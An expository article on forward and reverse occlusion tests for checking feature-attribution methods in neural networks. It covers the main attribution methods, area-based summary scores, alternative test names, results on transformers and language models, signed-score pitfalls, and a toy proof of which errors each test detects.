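# Forward and reverse occlusion tests for feature attribution in neural networks

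## Feature attribution and the problem of checking it

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining a single output of a neural network by scoring how much each input feature (a pixel, an image patch, a word) contributed to it. Researchers can check these scores with occlusion tests, in which they hide features step by step in order of score and record how quickly the network's accuracy falls. The forward test hides the highest-scoring features first, and a fast fall counts in the attribution's favour. The reverse test hides the lowest-scoring features first, and a slow fall counts in its favour.

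Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used a photograph of a small dog and a ball, which their network labelled "pomeranian". An attribution for that label gives every pixel or patch a score, and we would expect the dog's face to score high and the background low. Another network might sort news sentences into World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology. In the sentence "The club's shares rose after the final", "club" and "final" might have high scores for the label Sports, "the" a score near zero, and "shares" a negative score because it counts against Sports. An attribution is always for one input and one label, so the signs could well be reversed for Business.

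In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) write the input as $x = (x_1, \dots, x_N)$ and the network's score for class $c$ as $S_c(x)$. The attribution is a list $R^c = (R_1^c, \dots, R_N^c)$, with one number per feature. For images, people usually display the list as a heatmap, with red where a feature raises the class score and blue where it lowers it. The occlusion tests use only the ranking of these numbers.

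### How the main methods compute their scores

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the gradient, which is the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel. A large absolute value means that a tiny change to the pixel would change the score a lot. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* that the derivative shows what change would make a picture more or less car-like, which can differ from the evidence that the picture contains a car.

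Integrated gradients replaces the single derivative with an average. The user picks a baseline $\bar{x}$, often an input of all zeros, and the method averages the derivative along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

$$R_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\big(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x})\big)\, d\alpha$$

The scores add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(\bar{x})$, so they divide the whole difference in output among the features.

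*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with the class score at the output and passes it back one layer at a time. Each unit's share is divided among the units that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed (its activation times the connection weight), and the total stays the same from layer to layer. The method also works on text. *What is relevant in a text document?* explains that each input variable gets a value showing whether it counted for or against the class, and that this value is close to zero if the variable played no part.

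Grad-CAM works near the end of the network, where the image has shrunk to a stack of coarse grids called feature maps. It weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps together and sets negative values to zero. The result is blurry because the grids are coarse. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested several networks in which the grid had only 7 by 7 cells.

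Shapley values come from game theory. The score of feature $i$ is the average change in output when $i$ joins a set $S$ of other features:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup i) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ features and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present. The number of sets doubles with every extra feature, so in practice programs sample them. KernelSHAP estimates the same values with a weighted regression. LIME, a related method, fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on many altered copies of the input.

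An occlusion map is the simplest of all. Hide one feature, run the network again and record the drop, $S_c(x) - S_c(x_{[x_i=0]})$.

### Different answers and no answer key

These methods can rank inputs differently even when a model has only two. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a saver whose capital after ten years is $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the sums invested. The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, so the second ranks higher. But if the saver invested 1,000 in the first and 10 in the second, setting each sum to zero in turn lowers the capital by 1,050 and 100, so the first ranks higher. Integrated gradients and Shapley values with a zero baseline also give 1,050 and 100. Both rankings are correct, since the gradient measures the effect of investing one more unit and the other methods measure the effect of the whole sum invested.

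The choices are harder to spot in a deep network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces many disagreements to five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference input to compare with, which path to follow between the two inputs, which altered inputs count as nearby, and what quantity to conserve when working backward through the layers. Every method fixes at least one of these, often without the user noticing.

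In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured how much attribution methods disagree by running six of them on the same predictions. For a network that sorted news by topic, they compared the methods' lists of the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average text. For most pairs of methods, the share of words that held the same position in both lists was under 0.1. On photographs, the pixel rankings from integrated gradients and from SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image) had a rank correlation of 0.001, about what two random orderings would give. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed much more closely, with a correlation of about 0.90. But they score the same large patches and both fit a regression to altered images, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

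Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had run into such conflicts at work. In a separate user study, 86% of the responses showed that participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as sticking with a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

An attribution method that ranks well on one network may not rank well on another. Nishankar and colleagues ran 13 methods on eight image networks and ranked the ten that work on all eight by how often the top-scored pixel fell inside a box around the object. The average correlation between the networks' rankings was 0.35, where 1 would mean the rankings carried over perfectly. *HiLRP* (2026) reports a similar difficulty across 14 methods and ten architectures, with no earlier method reliable on every family of vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches).

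A list of the features the network actually used would settle whether an attribution is correct, but such lists hardly ever exist outside artificial test cases. Engineers can read every weight in a network, but no agreed procedure turns millions of weights into a ranking of pixels. Attribution methods are competing proposals for such a procedure.

Knowing the task does not help much in checking an attribution either, because models can rely on different features to make the same prediction. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares models on 20 datasets, among them logistic regression and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. In 76.8% of the pairs that made the same prediction, the models differed on at least one of their three most important features, and in 8.0% they shared none. Rerunning the tree-based attribution ten times on one model gave identical scores, so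 noise in the estimate does not explain the differences.

### Faithful and plausible

An attribution is faithful to the extent that it matches what the network uses. There is usually no known correct attribution to compare a heatmap with, so people are tempted to judge it by its plausibility, which is how well it fits what they find sensible. An attribution can be highly plausible and not at all faithful, or the reverse.

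The best-known example comes from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Some of the training photographs in its "carton" class, which covers cardboard boxes, carry a watermark in Chinese characters, usually across the centre. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes how a standard version of the network VGG16 learned to use the watermark as a sign of the class. Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, found that ImageNet classes such as "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe" are also affected. A heatmap that highlights the characters is faithful to the network even though it looks like a mistake to anyone who expected cardboard, while one that outlines the box would look right but hide the network's use of the watermark.

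In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a Fisher vector classifier (an older type of image model, not a neural network) with a deep neural network on the same pictures. About a fifth of the horse photographs in their dataset had a source tag in a corner. When they cut the tag out, the Fisher vector classifier's output weakened markedly, while the neural network's stayed virtually unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari switched the Fisher vector classifier's answer from car to horse. High attribution scores on the tag are therefore right for the Fisher vector classifier but wrong for the neural network, and nobody could tell this from the photograph alone. The neural network also used a shortcut, recognising aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding at the edges of the image.

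Cutting out the tag is a small occlusion test of a single feature that someone already suspected. A test of a whole ranking has to distinguish two kinds of error. A false positive is a feature ranked high although the network's output does not depend on it, and a false negative is a feature ranked low although the output does depend on it. Suppose VGG16's score for a photograph of a carton depends on the watermark and hardly at all on the carton's flaps. An attribution that ranks the flaps near the top contains a false positive, and one that ranks the watermark near the bottom contains a false negative. A person checking by eye might well accept both attributions.

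One error can occur without the other. In a ranking of 200 patches, a single irrelevant patch at the top pushes the rest down by only one place. That is too little to cause a false negative, which requires a relevant patch to rank far down the list.

Theorists have stricter conditions of the same kind. Sarpong and Commey list sensitivity, which requires a nonzero score for any feature that changes the prediction, and the dummy condition, which requires a score of zero for any feature that never changes it. A ranking can satisfy sensitivity and still be poor. For example, the watermark might have a tiny nonzero score and rank below every patch of cardboard.

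### Occlusion as a method and as a test

Zeiler and Fergus used occlusion to produce an attribution. To find out whether their network was locating the object or relying on its surroundings, they slid a grey square across each photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, covering the dog's face sharply reduced the probability of "pomeranian", and if the ball was still visible, the network's top prediction became "tennis ball". Plotting the drops by position gives a heatmap. Each region is uncovered when the square moves on, and the regions are not ranked until the end.

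An occlusion test starts with a ranking of the features, which can come from any method. The researcher hides features in that order and leaves them hidden, so the damage accumulates.

Both uses rest on the same operation, so they share its weak points. Ancona and colleagues found that occlusion maps changed with the size of the grey patch and centred on the main subject only when the patches were large. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) argue that the value that replaces a hidden feature also matters, both for Shapley values and for the tests of them. Testing an occlusion map by occlusion is also somewhat circular. If the test uses the same patches and the same replacement, the patch ranked first is by construction the one whose removal lowers the network's output most, so no other ranking can beat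 the map at the first step. The map may not keep this advantage at later steps, because it was made by hiding each patch alone.

Bach and colleagues published the first test of this kind in July 2015, in the paper that introduced LRP. They used small images of handwritten digits, in which nearly every pixel is black or white, and "hid" a pixel by flipping it to the opposite colour. When they flipped the highest-scored pixels first, the score of the true class fell quickly until the network switched to another digit. The score fell much more slowly when they flipped the pixels with scores closest to zero. They also flipped pixels at random for comparison. The near-zero version was a precursor of the reverse test, which starts with the lowest-scored pixels. Bach and colleagues started with the neutral ones because a strongly negative LRP score marks evidence against the class rather than irrelevance.

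Bach and colleagues also explained that checking whether the high scores fell on the ink would not have been enough, because blank pixels can matter. The empty space on the left of a 3 helps distinguish it from an 8, and when they flipped the highest-scored blank pixels, threes turned into eights. They doubted that flipping pixels would carry over directly to photographs, where a grey box may hide a flower but does little to hide a grey road.

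Two months later, Samek and colleagues, many of whom had also worked on the first paper, applied the test to colour photographs. Other papers often date this work to 2016. They replaced square regions of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours, most relevant region first, and compared three methods on 5,040 images from each of three collections. LRP scored best on all three. Gradient heatmaps came last, and on one collection they did worse than a random order. The group had invented LRP, and it argued that the test did not favour LRP because the scoring does not use LRP's conservation rule. By December 2015, *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) was presenting the two papers as a single line of development, from a demonstration on digits to a procedure for comparing methods.

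Samek and colleagues cared about the highly relevant regions and treated the order of the others as unimportant, so they measured only the forward direction. By 2024 both directions were in use, and Blücher and colleagues showed that the two can give contradictory results. When they replaced the removed features with patches from random training images, integrated gradients ranked first of three methods if the most influential features were removed first, but last if the least influential were removed first.

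## How the forward and reverse tests are run

A forward or reverse test needs a trained network, an attribution method and a set of inputs, often several thousand. On photographs, the forward test has seven steps:

1. Run the network on a photograph, choose the label to explain, and compute an attribution score for every pixel.
2. Divide the photograph into square patches and add up the scores inside each patch.
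3. Rank the patches by their totals.
4. Cover the highest-ranked patches, perhaps the top 5%, with a replacement value such as grey.
5. Run the same network on the altered photograph and record whether its answer is still right.
6. Cover the next 5% as well, and carry on until the whole photograph or some chosen share of it is hidden.
7. Do the same for every photograph and average the results at each step.

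The reverse test is identical except that it starts from the lowest-ranked patches. The network does not change, and the researcher does not recompute the scores during the test, so the whole curve depends on one ranking made for the intact photograph.

For text, the features are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, and many attribution methods score every number, so step 2 becomes a sum of those scores.

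Researchers group pixels into patches because hiding scattered single pixels often reveals little difference between attribution methods. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020) found this in *Restricting the Flow* with a related test that hides random sets of pixels and checks whether their total attribution score correlates with the drop in output. The correlations for all methods lay in the lowest tenth of the scale with single pixels, but spread over about three tenths of it with tiles of 8 by 8 pixels.

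The paper's forward and reverse tests hid one tile at a time and were run once with tiles of 8 by 8 pixels and once with tiles of 14 by 14. A standard input of 224 by 224 pixels has 784 of the small tiles or 256 of the large ones. Tile size can change which method ranks higher when scores are close. On ResNet-50, the paper's own attribution method beat GuidedGrad-CAM with the small tiles (0.573 to 0.565, on a score that combines both tests) but lost to it with the large ones (0.573 to 0.577).

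Every step requires another run of the network, so most researchers hide several patches at once. Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, hid from 10% to 90% of the pixels in steps of 10%. They used only 4,000 of the standard set of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, because computing heatmaps for all of them would have taken too long. Nine steps in each direction on 4,000 photographs still require 72,000 runs for each attribution method.

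### Areas under and over the curve

Suppose a network sorts photographs into ten equally common classes and is right 90% of the time. A test in five steps, each hiding another 20% of the photograph, might give these accuracies:

| Share hidden | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward test | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Reverse test | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

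Both curves end at 0.10. Fully covered photographs all look the same, so the network gives them all the same answer, which is right one time in ten.

The usual summary is the area under the curve (AUC). Let $a_k$ be the accuracy after step $k$ and $q_k$ the share hidden by then. Joining the points with straight lines gives

$$\text{AUC} = \sum_{k=1}^{L} \frac{a_{k-1}+a_k}{2}\,(q_k - q_{k-1})$$

where $L$ is the number of steps. For the forward curve this is $0.2 \times (0.70 + 0.40 + 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.10) = 0.32$. For the reverse curve it is $0.2 \times (0.89 + 0.865 + 0.80 + 0.675 + 0.35) = 0.716$. A good attribution has a small area in the forward test and a large one in the reverse test.

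Samek and colleagues used a different summary in their 2015 comparison, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). It is the average drop from the starting value:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \Big\rangle$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the input after $k$ steps, $f$ is the network's score for the class, and the angle brackets stand for an average over all inputs. The same calculation works for accuracy. The drops in the forward curve are 0, 0.40, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.80, so the AOPC is $3.30/6 = 0.55$. For the reverse curve it is $1.32/6 = 0.22$. The preferred directions switch, so a high AOPC is good in the forward test and a low one is good in the reverse test.

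The two summaries give almost the same information. Subtracting the forward AUC from the starting accuracy gives 0.58, slightly more than the AOPC of 0.55, because the AUC gives the first and last points half weight, while the AOPC weights every point equally. The difference disappears with many small steps.

Neither number means much without its setting. A network that starts at 0.90 has further to fall than one that starts at 0.60, so Schulz and colleagues rescale the curve before measuring it:

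$$s(x) = \frac{p(y|x) - b}{t_1 - b}$$

Here $p(y|x)$ is the network's probability for the class, $t_1$ is its average top probability on intact photographs, and $b$ is its average output on fully covered ones. The scaled curve therefore starts near 1 and ends near 0. Applying the same scaling to the example, with 0.90 and 0.10 as the reference points, gives areas of 0.275 and 0.77.

The area also depends on the range tested. A flat curve at 1 has an area of 0.8 if the test runs from 10% to 90%, unless the researcher divides by the width of the range. For these reasons, comparing areas across papers is risky, and comparing the order of the methods is safer. When Kurek and colleagues repeated the tests of a 2024 paper on vision transformers, their areas did not exactly match the published ones, but the methods ranked in broadly the same order.

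### Accuracy or class score

For a single photograph, accuracy is either 0 or 1. If hiding a dog's face cuts the probability of "dog" from 0.95 to 0.55, the network still answers "dog" and accuracy does not change. In another photograph, "dog" might slip from 0.41 to 0.39 while "wolf" rises to 0.40, and this much smaller change takes accuracy from 1 to 0. Averaging over thousands of photographs smooths the accuracy curve, but the curve still depends mostly on photographs where the top two classes have similar probabilities.

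A class score can change even when the network's answer stays the same. The score can be a probability or the raw score from which the network computes that probability. If hiding a patch lowers the raw scores of all classes by the same amount, the raw scores show a change but the probabilities do not.

Some researchers count an answer as correct if it matches the true label, and others if it matches the network's answer for the intact photograph. With the second method, the curve starts at 100%, and photographs that the network originally got wrong can still be used to test an explanation of its mistake.

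In *Learning to Explain*, Barkan, Asher and colleagues (2023) scored the same kind of blackout by whether the network's top answer had changed and, separately, by the probability of that answer. On a vision transformer, the two measures ranked seven attribution methods identically in both the forward and reverse tests.

In the reverse test on ResNet-101, an older type of image network, Barkan and colleagues' proposed method, LTX, ranked first of eight methods on unchanged answers (61.1 against 55.8 for the next best) but sixth on probability. Some of this difference may come from tuning, since a method tuned on one measure can be expected to score better on it. LTX trains a second network to draw the heatmaps and keeps the version that does best on the changed-answer measure, and the probability results came from versions selected on the forward test.

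### The same tests under other names

Researchers use at least four pairs of names for these tests:

| Forward test | Reverse test | Difference from the procedure above |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first (MoRF) | Least relevant first (LeRF) | None |
| Positive perturbation | Negative perturbation | None |
| Deletion | Insertion | Insertion adds features to an empty input |
| Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Both measure the drop in probability after one cut, or a few |

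"Positive" and "negative" perturbation refer to the order in which a test hides features, not to the sign of their scores. A positive perturbation test may hide features with negative scores in its later steps.

The insertion test starts with a blank input and uncovers the highest-ranked features first. A fast rise in the class score counts in the attribution's favour. In its catalogue of evaluation methods, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) treats insertion in this order as equivalent to deleting the least relevant features first.

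With ten patches, three steps of insertion leave the three highest-ranked patches visible and the other seven blank. Seven steps of the reverse test produce the same image by blanking the seven lowest-ranked patches. Every other insertion step also matches a step of the reverse test, so the insertion curve is the reverse curve read from right to left, and the area under the two curves is identical.

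The equivalence holds only if both tests use the same replacement for hidden pixels. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), which popularised deletion and insertion, used two different replacements. Its deletion test set removed pixels to a constant value, while its insertion test started from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and sharpened it region by region. This insertion test is a reverse test with blur as the replacement, and its intermediate images differ from those of a reverse test with grey patches. The deletion and insertion scores therefore differ in both the order of hiding and the replacement used.

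Barkan and colleagues took the name "insertion" from *RISE*, but their test blacks out pixels, starting with the lowest-ranked. This is an ordinary reverse test, and its scores are not comparable with those from insertion tests that start from a blurred image.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency come from research on text. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) defined them in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that mark the words behind their answers. Let $r$ be the marked words and $p$ the probability of the predicted class:

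$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop after removing the marked words, so it is one point on a forward curve. Sufficiency is the drop after removing everything else, so it is one point on a reverse curve. If the values in the five-step example were probabilities and $r$ were the top 20% of features, comprehensiveness would be $0.90 - 0.50 = 0.40$ and sufficiency would be $0.90 - 0.60 = 0.30$. Despite its name, a lower sufficiency score is better. When the attribution gives scores rather than a fixed set of marked words, DeYoung and colleagues use several cutoffs and average the drops, much like the AOPC.

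### Results on transformers

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, ran both tests on networks that answer questions about photographs. For 10,000 questions, they removed either image tokens or text tokens in order of relevance and tracked accuracy. When their method ranked the image tokens, LXMERT kept most of its accuracy in the reverse test after losing more than 80% of them.

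Part of that resilience is unrelated to the attribution. Accuracy never reached zero, even with every image token removed, because the network still received the question and could guess the answer. This was true for all the methods, so the comparison between them is still fair.

They also tested a standard vision transformer on ImageNet. An adapted version of Grad-CAM did worst on both tests, with an area of 34.1% in the forward test and 41.5% in the reverse test. Of the two best methods, one had areas of 17.0% and 54.2% and the other 17.3% and 54.6%, so each did better on one test by less than half a percentage point.

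The two tests can disagree more than this. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) compared AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, with PA-LRP, their own extension of it. A transformer receives information about each token's position as well as its content, and PA-LRP gives credit for both. On the largest of three image networks, PA-LRP was better in both tests, with the forward area falling from 10.8 to 9.9 and the reverse area rising from 52.2 to 55.0. On the smallest network, the reverse area rose more, from 43.8 to 50.1, but the forward area got worse, rising from 2.8 to 3.6, so the two tests favored different methods.

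Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, applied the tests to transformers that identify 200 species of birds. The networks divide each photograph into a 14 by 14 grid. Kibria and Lafond hid patches in steps of 5%, filled them with the median colour of the training photographs, and tracked the probability of the correct species. One of their two attribution methods, attention rollout, combines the network's attention weights across layers. The other also weights them by gradients. The areas for networks trained only to classify were:

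| Network | Attribution method | Forward area (lower is better) | Reverse area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Attention rollout | 0.120 | 0.782 |
| ViT-B/16 | Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.176 | 0.772 |
| ViT-L/16 (larger) | Attention rollout | 0.181 | 0.751 |
| ViT-L/16 (larger) | Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.143 | 0.769 |

Both tests favor attention rollout on the smaller network and gradient weighting on the larger one. The results for the larger network are less certain because they cover a third as many comparisons, but they fit the earlier finding by Nishankar and colleagues that an attribution method can rank well on one network and poorly on another.

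Kibria and Lafond were mainly interested in comparing networks. They trained a second ViT-B/16 to write captions before training it to classify. With attention rollout, its forward area was lower than the first network's (0.090 against 0.120), and they concluded that it depends more heavily on a small set of meaningful regions. But its reverse area was also lower (0.714 against 0.782). A network that is more sensitive to missing patches would show the same pattern, because its probability would fall faster whatever order the patches were hidden in. Hiding patches at random in both networks would help distinguish these explanations.

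Bakish and colleagues also ran tests on language models. They used versions of LLaMA-2 that they had trained to classify film reviews, and LLaMA-3 8B without extra training. The "generation" version of the test starts from an empty text and adds tokens, most relevant first. The "pruning" version starts from the full text and removes tokens, least relevant first. Two scores summarize the results. AUAC is high when the model recovers its answer from few tokens. AU-MSE adds up the squared differences from the model's output on the full text, so lower values are better.

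Replacing AttnLRP with PA-LRP raised the AUAC for LLaMA-2 7B from 0.779 to 0.796 in the generation version of the test and from 0.777 to 0.790 in the pruning version. For LLaMA-3, the AUAC rose from 0.365 to 0.377 on multiple-choice questions in the generation version, and from 0.559 to 0.562 on next-token prediction for Wikipedia articles. These gains are small, and the models are far smaller than the leading ones of 2026.

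Generation is an insertion test and pruning is a reverse test, so the two should give nearly the same result, and for LLaMA-2 7B they do. For AttnLRP on the smaller Tiny-LLaMA, however, the AU-MSE was 8.07 in generation and 4.03 in pruning, so the two versions probably did not use the same masked texts. Neither version removes the most relevant tokens first, so these language-model results contain no forward test.

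### Signed scores

The reverse test hides the "lowest-ranked" features first, but that term is ambiguous for many attribution methods. Integrated gradients, LRP and Shapley values, for example, all give negative scores to evidence against a class. Suppose three patches have scores of +5, 0 and −4. Ranking by signed score means the test first hides the −4 patch, which matters a great deal, while ranking by absolute value means it first hides the 0 patch, which should not matter at all. Bach and colleagues avoided the problem in 2015 by starting with the scores closest to zero, but many later researchers sorted by signed score.

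With signed ranking, the curve of a good attribution should rise before it falls. If the −4 is correct, for example, hiding that patch should raise the class score. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2020) tested for this rise in *Learning Propagation Rules for Attribution Map Generation* by hiding up to 5% of the pixels and tracking the raw score of the predicted class on three ImageNet networks. When the lowest-ranked pixels were hidden first, the score rose only with their own method. It fell with every other method, which suggests that many pixels with strongly negative scores were supporting the class.

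Yang and colleagues trained their method for almost exactly what the reverse test measures. Its training objective rewards a rise in the class score when the negative pixels are hidden. When they removed the sign-aware part of the objective, the reverse curve became much worse and the forward curve slightly better. Their result shows that pixels with a real negative effect exist and that a method can find them. It is weaker evidence that the other methods are poor explanations in general, since none of them was trained for this test.

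Accuracy can rise as well. Subramanian, Gururani and colleagues (2022), in *Anomalous Behaviour in Loss-Gradient Based Interpretability Methods*, tested small networks that recognise handwritten digits and a network that detects singing in recordings. They took the gradient of the loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the true label, and replaced hidden inputs with the dataset mean. On the ten digits, the intact network was right 99.0% of the time. Its accuracy in percent after hiding pixels was:

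| Share hidden | Random order | Lowest first, signed | Lowest first, absolute | Highest first, signed | Highest first, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.4 | 99.6 | 99.0 | 58.5 | 69.3 |
| 30% | 92.8 | 98.5 | 98.7 | 45.9 | 36.8 |
| 50% | 73.0 | 97.8 | 97.9 | 41.6 | 25.2 |
| 70% | 42.7 | 96.5 | 95.2 | 36.2 | 18.8 |
| 90% | 20.5 | 89.2 | 77.2 | 22.4 | 14.0 |

Hiding the tenth of pixels with the lowest signed scores cut the network's errors by more than half. Hiding the tenth with the lowest absolute scores left accuracy unchanged, as would be expected if those pixels had no influence. A network that only had to distinguish the digits 0 and 1 was still right 99.5% of the time after all but two of the 784 pixels were hidden in order of signed score, compared with 55% when pixels were hidden at random.

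The scores come from the loss, which depends on the true label, so the ranking contains information about the correct answer. If the network misclassifies a 4 as a 9, the gradient of the loss identifies the pixels that make the digit look less like a 4, and hiding them can correct the mistake. An attribution for the predicted class, 9, would instead rank the evidence against 9 at the bottom, and hiding that evidence would increase the network's confidence in the wrong prediction. A rise in the predicted class's score is therefore a normal result of signed ranking, but a rise in accuracy above its starting point is a sign that the true label may have leaked into the attribution.

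The results for a raw gradient also depend on the replacement value. The gradient's sign shows whether brightening a pixel would raise the network's output, but hiding a pixel may brighten or darken it. When Subramanian and colleagues replaced hidden pixels with the brightest value in the image instead of the mean, the effects of hiding the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked pixels swapped.

Under signed ranking, a patch with a score of −4 ranks last and would count as a false negative, even if −4 is exactly right. The simplest remedy is to rank by absolute value, which suits the question of whether the output depends on a feature at all, in either direction. But the forward test then hides strong evidence for and against the class together. The rise in output from hiding evidence against the class partly cancels the fall from hiding evidence for it, so a correct attribution can have a forward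 curve that falls slowly. AU-MSE measures the squared change in output, which counts a rise and a fall alike. This avoids cancellation between inputs, but opposite effects within one input can still offset each other.

On the digits, neither ranking is better throughout. In the forward test, signed ranking did more damage at 10% and absolute ranking did more from 30% onwards. A likely reason is that signed ranking removes the evidence for the true digit first but leaves the evidence against its rivals until late, while absolute ranking removes both early, so the network has little evidence left.

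Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, tested positive and negative scores separately. Using a model that recognises handwritten zeros, they hid the top 10% of positively scored pixels in one run and the top 10% of negatively scored pixels in another. The prediction should fall in the first run and rise in the second, and separating the runs keeps these opposite effects from cancelling. Their method, DeepSHAP, did better than KernelSHAP and LIME in both runs and about as well as a much slower sampling method. However, the test leaves out features with scores near zero, which a reverse test by absolute value hides first.

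Chen and colleagues found more evidence that the target of the explanation matters. For a model that predicts deaths from health records, they computed separate scores for the model's output and its loss. When they hid features by output score, the average loss rose whether the scores were positive or negative. It fell only when they hid features with positive loss scores, which had pushed the model away from the true outcome. They had deliberately produced the same effect that appeared in the digit experiment.

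Many methods for transformers discard negative values before ranking the features. Chefer and colleagues set negative contributions to zero before averaging over attention heads, and Bakish and colleagues add up only the positive relevance of each token. This prevents large positive and negative values from cancelling out. But features that count against the class can then get the same score of zero as features with no influence. If many features tie at the bottom, the start of the reverse curve depends on how the program breaks ties.

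Pooling pixel scores into patches raises the same issue of sign, even for researchers who rank by absolute value. For example, a patch's only nonzero scores might be +3 and −3. If the program adds the scores first, the total is 0 and the patch ranks at the bottom. If it takes absolute values first, the total is 6 and the patch may rank near the top.

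## Why the forward test is said to catch false positives and the reverse test false negatives

In an example from Schulz and colleagues, a network labels a photograph "locomotive" and the heatmap for that label highlights the train tracks. The heatmap may be right, but the tracks could also be a false positive, and the locomotive, which received a low score, could be a false negative.

When an explanation ranks the tracks highest and the locomotive low, a forward test hides the tracks first. If the network still predicts "locomotive", the tracks' high rank looks like a false positive. A reverse test hides the locomotive early and the tracks last. If the prediction changes immediately, the locomotive's low rank looks like a false negative. DFKI's catalogue describes removing the most relevant features first as a check of an explanation's "correctness", and removing the least relevant first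 as a check of its "completeness".

### The premises

The argument rests on three premises:

1. Hiding an irrelevant input leaves the output unchanged.
2. Hiding a relevant input lowers the output at once, unless the output has already collapsed.
3. The output collapses before the test reaches the far end of the ranking.

If an irrelevant input is ranked near the top, the forward test occludes it early, and by premise 1 the curve stays flat for that step. Every later fall comes one step later, so the area under the curve grows. If a relevant input is ranked near the bottom, the reverse test occludes it early, and by premise 2 the curve falls early and its area shrinks. For its deletion test, which blurs 1.8% of a photograph at a time, *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) states much the same assumption, that removing the most relevant regions should reduce the class score significantly.

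These two premises show only that each test responds to one kind of error. The usual claim also implies that the forward test reveals little about false negatives and the reverse test little about false positives, which requires premise 3. The forward test hides an important input last if it is wrongly ranked at the bottom. If the output has already collapsed by then, the mistake does not affect the curve. Otherwise, the missed input holds the curve up until the final step, and the false negative shows in the forward test too. An irrelevant input at the top of the ranking has the mirror-image effect on the reverse test.

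Any of the premises can fail. The replacement value may disturb the network, another input may carry the same evidence as the hidden one, or the output may decline gradually instead of dropping sharply.

### Proof for an AND model

All three premises hold in a toy network with $n$ inputs. The network outputs 1, the correct answer, when all the relevant inputs are visible, and 0 otherwise. An attribution ranks the inputs from 1, the highest, to $n$. Let $a$ be the best rank among the relevant inputs and $b$ the worst.

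After $k$ steps, the forward test has hidden the inputs ranked 1 to $k$. These include a relevant input exactly when $k \geq a$, so the forward curve falls at step $a$.

After $k$ steps, the reverse test has hidden the inputs ranked $n-k+1$ to $n$. These include a relevant input exactly when $n-k+1 \leq b$, or equivalently $k \geq n-b+1$. The reverse curve therefore falls at step $n-b+1$.

So the forward result depends only on the best-ranked relevant input and the reverse result only on the worst-ranked one. Take six inputs, of which A, B and C are relevant and D, E and F are not:

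| Ranking | Best relevant rank | Worst relevant rank | Forward curve falls at step | Reverse curve falls at step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCDEF | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| ABDEFC | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| ADBECF | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| DEABCF | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

ABCDEF is a perfect ranking. Moving C to the bottom gives ABDEFC, in which C is a clear false negative. The forward curve still falls at step 1, but the reverse curve now falls at step 1 instead of step 4. Changing ADBECF to DEABCF puts two irrelevant inputs, D and E, at the top. The forward curve then falls at step 3 instead of step 1, while the reverse curve still falls at step 2. The standard argument predicts both results.

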